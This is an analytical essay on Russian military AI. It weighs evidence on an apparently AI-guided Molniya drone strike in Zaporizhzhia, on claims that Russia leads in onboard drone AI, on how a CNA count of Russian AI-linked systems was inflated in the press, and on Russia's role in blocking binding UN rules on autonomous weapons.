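Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times that nobody had been controlling the Molniya drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. One was unencrypted, and the experts said it held pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the software could recognise.

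They say an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was to choose what to hit. The software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

There is no serious doubt about the deaths, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its product. The newspaper's reporters saw two of the AI-equipped drones and photographed the computer in each, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

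The missing antennas and the radio silence are also good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't prove that software chose the target, because a drone without a radio could fly to a preprogrammed point. That claim depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts read and described. Because the drone missed, the place where it exploded gives little clue to what it was aiming at. An independent examination of the recovered computers could settle much of this.

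The Insider reports that Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include the wounded.

In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion piece for The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) takes the strike as a sign that Russia, though it lags in the most advanced general-purpose models, is becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war because it has invested in narrow uses. Bondar's findings support him on the narrow uses. The claim that Russia is becoming a leader is harder to justify from a single strike that missed, and Dubow writes only that the strike "may be" the first of its kind.

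Anna Nadibaidze argues that talk of "killer robots" misses what matters about the strike, according to Meduza's November podcast episode *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026). The investigators' account gives at least one reason to agree with her. Even if the software picked out the propane tanks, a person had already chosen to send an armed drone to a civilian petrol station.

Kontur, the Ukrainian think tank that mapped Russia's AI industry, later said that there are no known fully autonomous drones. This seems to contradict the Ukrainian investigators, but the two may define autonomy differently. If the investigators are right about the code, the Zaporizhzhia drone would count as autonomous under the US directive that Edmonds and colleagues used, but not under a stricter definition that also required the machine to choose its own mission. Alternatively, Kontur may have found the evidence insufficient.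 Either way, "a drone that probably chose its final target" is a more accurate description than "fully autonomous".

### Is Russia ahead of Ukraine?

Nadibaidze thinks Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology and is widely known as "Flash", told the Ukrainian technology site DOU in September 2026 that Russia had moved ahead in one important area, running neural networks (the software that recognises objects in images) on board drones. Trotsenko (2026), in *ИИ на борту дронов* ("AI on board drones"), reports that Beskrestnov named the V2U and the Molniya. He said Ukraine has similar prototypes but can't yet make them in comparable numbers, whereas Russia has been using its versions widely along the whole front.

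He gave an example at a later press briefing, which UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* covered in November. A drone can be instructed to find a railway line, follow it to a train and attack the locomotive. Jamming satellite signals would not stop it, because it navigates by camera.

The two views are compatible. Nadibaidze is judging military AI in general, including command software, where the Russians' own assessment supports her. CSIS reports that in early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. Ukraine already had Delta, a system that maps the battlefield and has drone control built in, while Russia was still trying to field an equivalent. The gap may have narrowed since.

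Beskrestnov is talking only about AI on board drones. His view deserves weight because Ukrainian officials don't usually like to admit that Russia is ahead, although such a warning also helps make the case for more money. The scale is less certain. In August Meduza wrote that both sides had so far used machine vision in large numbers only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. The launch figures for the Molniya fit that description. There is no comparable count of drones that search for targets on their own, and Ukraine has been testing its own drones of this type in Russian-occupied Crimea.

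## What do the findings say about an AI arms race?

The findings fit several separate contests better than a single AI arms race. Russia is far behind in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but competes well in cheap AI for drones. Writers on the arms race discuss Russian military AI as a whole and rarely mention GUNID.

### Putin's remark

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said of AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) noted that analysts often quote these words and conclude that Russia develops military AI because it has to compete with the US and China. In September 2026 Dubow still cited the remark as a sign that Putin had understood AI's importance early.

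Putin's remark is weak evidence of a policy. He predicted what a leader in AI would gain, but didn't mention weapons or set a goal for Russia. Two years later he stated a more modest aim, that Russia "must, and can, become one of the global leaders" in AI.

His actions are another reason for doubt. Dubow argues that Putin's foreign policy consistently undermined Russian AI. The seizure of Crimea cut Russian academics off from foreign colleagues just as the AI boom was starting, years before the wartime emigration. A leader who really thought AI would decide who rules the world might have tried harder to protect Russian AI, although Putin may simply have misjudged the damage.

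Nadibaidze accepts that Russia is partly motivated by a wish to compete, but she also points to modernisation and status. Russia has a very long border to patrol, a shrinking pool of soldiers and a smaller defence budget than the US or China, so cameras, drones and decision aids would appeal to it anyway. Its leaders also see AI as a successor to space exploration and nuclear weapons, which marked Russia out as a great power.

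Russia's wish to modernise its military is easier to separate from an arms race than its wish for status. Russia would still have to guard its border if the US stopped all work on AI, but its status depends on how it compares with other countries. Nadibaidze quotes the analyst Vadim Kozyulin, who described combat robots as a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge US technological leadership.

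Zysk gives rivalry more weight. In her account, Russia hopes AI will close the gap with Western forces and fears what its adversaries could do with it. Nadibaidze's paper came out a month before the full-scale invasion. Since the invasion, the need to beat Ukraine has probably mattered more than any of these motives, at least for drones.

### How a count of weapons travelled

CNA's 2021 study contains a long list of Russian military systems with some link to AI or autonomy. Edmonds and colleagues wanted to map the whole field, so a single mention of either was enough to get a system onto the list. They then sorted the systems into four stages, based on announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists:

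1. **Basic research:** an organisation has announced that it is working on the technology.
2. **Prototype development and field tests:** it has announced a prototype and is trying it out.
3. **Fielded prototype:** a small number are going through tougher tests, possibly in Syria.
4. **Accepted and in production:** the military has approved the system for its units.

A system could therefore qualify even if little more than a press release existed. Some entries have little to do with combat, such as a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings. Others are widely used by militaries but have no clear AI. For the Orlan-10, a mass-produced reconnaissance drone, the column on AI and autonomy mentions only its reconnaissance role.

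The study describes some systems in more detail, including the POM-3 anti-personnel landmine. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm checks whether they resemble those of a soldier carrying equipment. If the mine detects a threat within range, it throws its warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it explodes. The head of the institute that developed the mine said it could tell a soldier from a farmer.

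The CNA researchers could not establish what part AI played in the POM-3 mine. Some earlier sea mines already recognised ships by comparing their sounds with recordings. The POM-3 might use machine learning, or it might compare footsteps with a fixed pattern, which would be automation rather than AI. It was also unclear what assumptions about how soldiers and civilians walk were built into the mine, which could mistake a farmer carrying a heavy load for a soldier. The mine is dangerous with or without AI, but it is weak evidence of Russian progress in AI.

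The POM-3 mine was shown in 2019 at the ministry's ARMY exhibition, where GUNID picks the AI projects, but it is unclear whether GUNID picked the mine.

The study's caveats dropped out as it reached a wider audience. Newsweek covered it the day it came out, in O'Connor's *Russia Is Building an Army of Robot Weapons* (2021). In June Lieutenant General Michael Groen, whose Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had commissioned the study, told National Defense magazine that CNA had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems. The magazine published the figure in July in Tadjdeh's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021), and the American Security Council Foundation, a US defence group, reposted the article two days later.

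| Date in 2021 | Source | How it describes the systems |
|---|---|---|
| May | Edmonds and colleagues | "found in reporting to be associated with AI and/or autonomy" |
| 24 May | O'Connor's headline | "an Army of Robot Weapons" |
| June | Groen, as reported by Tadjdeh | "AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development" |
| 20 July | Tadjdeh's headline | "Expanding Fleet of AI-Enabled Weapons" |

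Groen kept the point about stages of development, but "AI-enabled" is a much stronger description than CNA's. "Fleet" is stronger still because it suggests that Russia already has the weapons. A single count also can't show that anything is expanding. Tadjdeh's article is more measured than its headline. It ends with Edmonds and Bendett discussing the weaknesses of Russia's state-led AI sector, including Skolkovo, a planned Russian Silicon Valley that mostly fell short.

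Russia's own numbers are also hard to use. In 2014 the defence ministry set a goal of making 30% of its combat power robotic by 2025. According to Nadibaidze, that could include partly autonomous systems, so the ministry had wide discretion over what to count.

### Groen's better argument

Groen's warning did not depend on the number. He pointed out that Russia had not led the development of the internet or computer networking but had become a leader in using them for cyberattacks and cybercrime. Its weakness in commercial and academic AI research therefore did not guarantee weakness in military AI.

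Others made similar arguments at the time. Chatham House (2021) noted that Western observers were generally sceptical of Russia's potential in emerging technologies, but it thought discounting Russia's ability to use AI against US and NATO interests would be unwise. CNA's summary of its study by Edmonds and colleagues describes Russia as a country that may not drive AI innovation but does invest in it and capitalise on it.

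The war has largely confirmed Groen's view of drones, which Russia now mass-produces with simple AI and foreign chips. The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect, though, because a hacker can reuse the same code at almost no cost, while Russia needs another onboard computer for every drone. It fits drones better than command software, which needs reliable networks and well-organised data across a whole army.

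General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a weaker case in June 2021. Tadjdeh reports him as saying that Russia had invested enormous resources in AI, big data and software. That is hard to reconcile with CNA's description of Russia's AI sector as underfunded, although Hyten may have had access to secret figures on military spending.

### How each side cites the other

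The prevalent view in Russia was that a human should stay in the loop, but Edmonds and colleagues found that some Russians thought total autonomy was inevitable in future wars, partly because of how they interpreted US intentions.

In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged its government to "embrace the AI competition". Nadibaidze gives this as an example of the pressure that Russian officials see coming from the US, and she warns of a "vicious competitive cycle". Groen's list of 150 Russian systems could contribute to this cycle from the American side, because it makes it easier to justify his centre's work of spreading AI through the US Defense Department. Nadibaidze doesn't think the cycle is inevitable, since policymakers still choose how to use the technology.

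A more recent example is Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026). In October, the military analyst Alexei Leonkov discussed a new Russian military centre that trains AI for drones. He said the adversary helping Ukraine was testing military AI against Russia, and the headline presented the centre as a response to NATO.

Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Leonkov was commenting on the centre, not announcing it, so his account is better evidence of how Russians defend the project than of why the ministry started it. The ministry had good reasons to build such a centre anyway, because it has plenty of combat footage and needs drones that work despite jamming.

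State media have also presented Russia as ahead. Four months earlier, Sputnik's *West Lags Behind Russia's Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026) quoted another military expert, Alexander Sinyugin, who credited cheap drones with driving Russian advances on all fronts. Coverage that can present Russia as either ahead or responding is weak evidence of its real position.

### One race or several?

US and Chinese companies are the main competitors in frontier models, and Russia is years behind them. In cheap battlefield AI, Russia's main competitor is Ukraine, and success depends on factories, parts and quick feedback from the front at least as much as on research. Dubow's view is that Russia is becoming a leader in narrow military uses of AI, but most of the evidence for this compares Russia with Ukraine, so it doesn't establish a lead over the US or China.

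Signs of this specialisation appeared before the war. Nadibaidze cites a study of patents from 2005 to 2019 in which Russia accounted for about 2% of the world's robotics patents but 17% of those for military robotics. The patents suggest where Russia was putting its effort, though they don't show whether the robots worked. Nadibaidze concludes that Russia did not need cutting-edge AI to be an influential actor.

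For now, treating frontier models and drone AI as separate contests explains the evidence better than treating them as one race. The two are still connected, because Russia uses foreign chips and open models and so benefits from frontier research it could not have done itself. If armies come to trust frontier models to plan operations or find flaws in enemy software, Russia's lag in those models could hurt it more on the battlefield.

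If there is one race, the priority for export controls is to keep Russia from getting the large chips that train frontier models. Existing controls have done this fairly well, but they work much less well on the small computers in drones. To slow down battlefield AI, governments would do better to trace the parts in recovered drones and blacklist the firms that supply them. They could also act on the AI companies' warnings that Tucker reported.

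The idea of a single AI race also matters for defence spending. Hyten said the challenge was "to not just keep up with them but stay ahead of them". A government that accepts this idea would probably pay for a general lead in AI, but that lead alone would do little to stop a cheap drone that steers by camera and is unaffected by jamming. Stopping such drones takes large numbers of affordable interceptors, guns and other defences. CNA's count doesn't help a government decide how many to buy, because it counts a rescue drone the same as a mass-produced weapon.

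Whether AI competition is one race or several separate contests also matters for arms control. In a single race, any country that accepts limits risks falling behind. If the contests are separate, a treaty could restrict weapons that choose their own targets and leave most AI research alone. Russian diplomats have rejected this idea, arguing that civilian and military autonomy are hard to tell apart and that an early ban could hold back useful technology.

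### Russia and rules on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Russia attended every meeting from 2014 until it stayed away in September 2020. According to Edmonds and colleagues, Russia argued that these weapons had no agreed definition, that existing humanitarian law was enough, and that the weapons did not exist yet.

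Nadibaidze noticed that Russian officials said something different at home. In 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could fight autonomously. Shoigu may have been exaggerating. Both claims can be right only if "autonomous" means different things in each, and the definitions did differ. The defence ministry's working definition included remotely controlled machines and excluded munitions, while Russian diplomats wanted the UN to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems.

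The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was a chance to start negotiating a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes a coalition of 50 states that wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Russia, the US and Israel were among those opposing a timetable for binding rules. On the opening day, Russia held up the conference in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

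*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of the plan was in dispute, and supporters spent Friday night making concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required the instrument to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3.30 a.m.

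States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that more than 100 states had wanted new law, but the consensus rule forced them to accept the weaker text. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said about a closed meeting. He writes that the US as well as Russia weakened the text, and that either country can now veto binding rules under the convention.

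Russia has resisted limits, as Edmonds and colleagues predicted in 2021 that it would for as long as autonomous systems remained a defence priority. Its claim that the weapons don't exist has become much harder to defend. In October Leonkov said it would be wrong to call Russian military AI "fully autonomous", because people still oversee it. He also said that some air-defence missile systems engage targets automatically, and that aircraft and ships could do the same. A treaty limited to "fully autonomous" weapons might cover none of these. It might not even cover the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, because a person chose where to send it.
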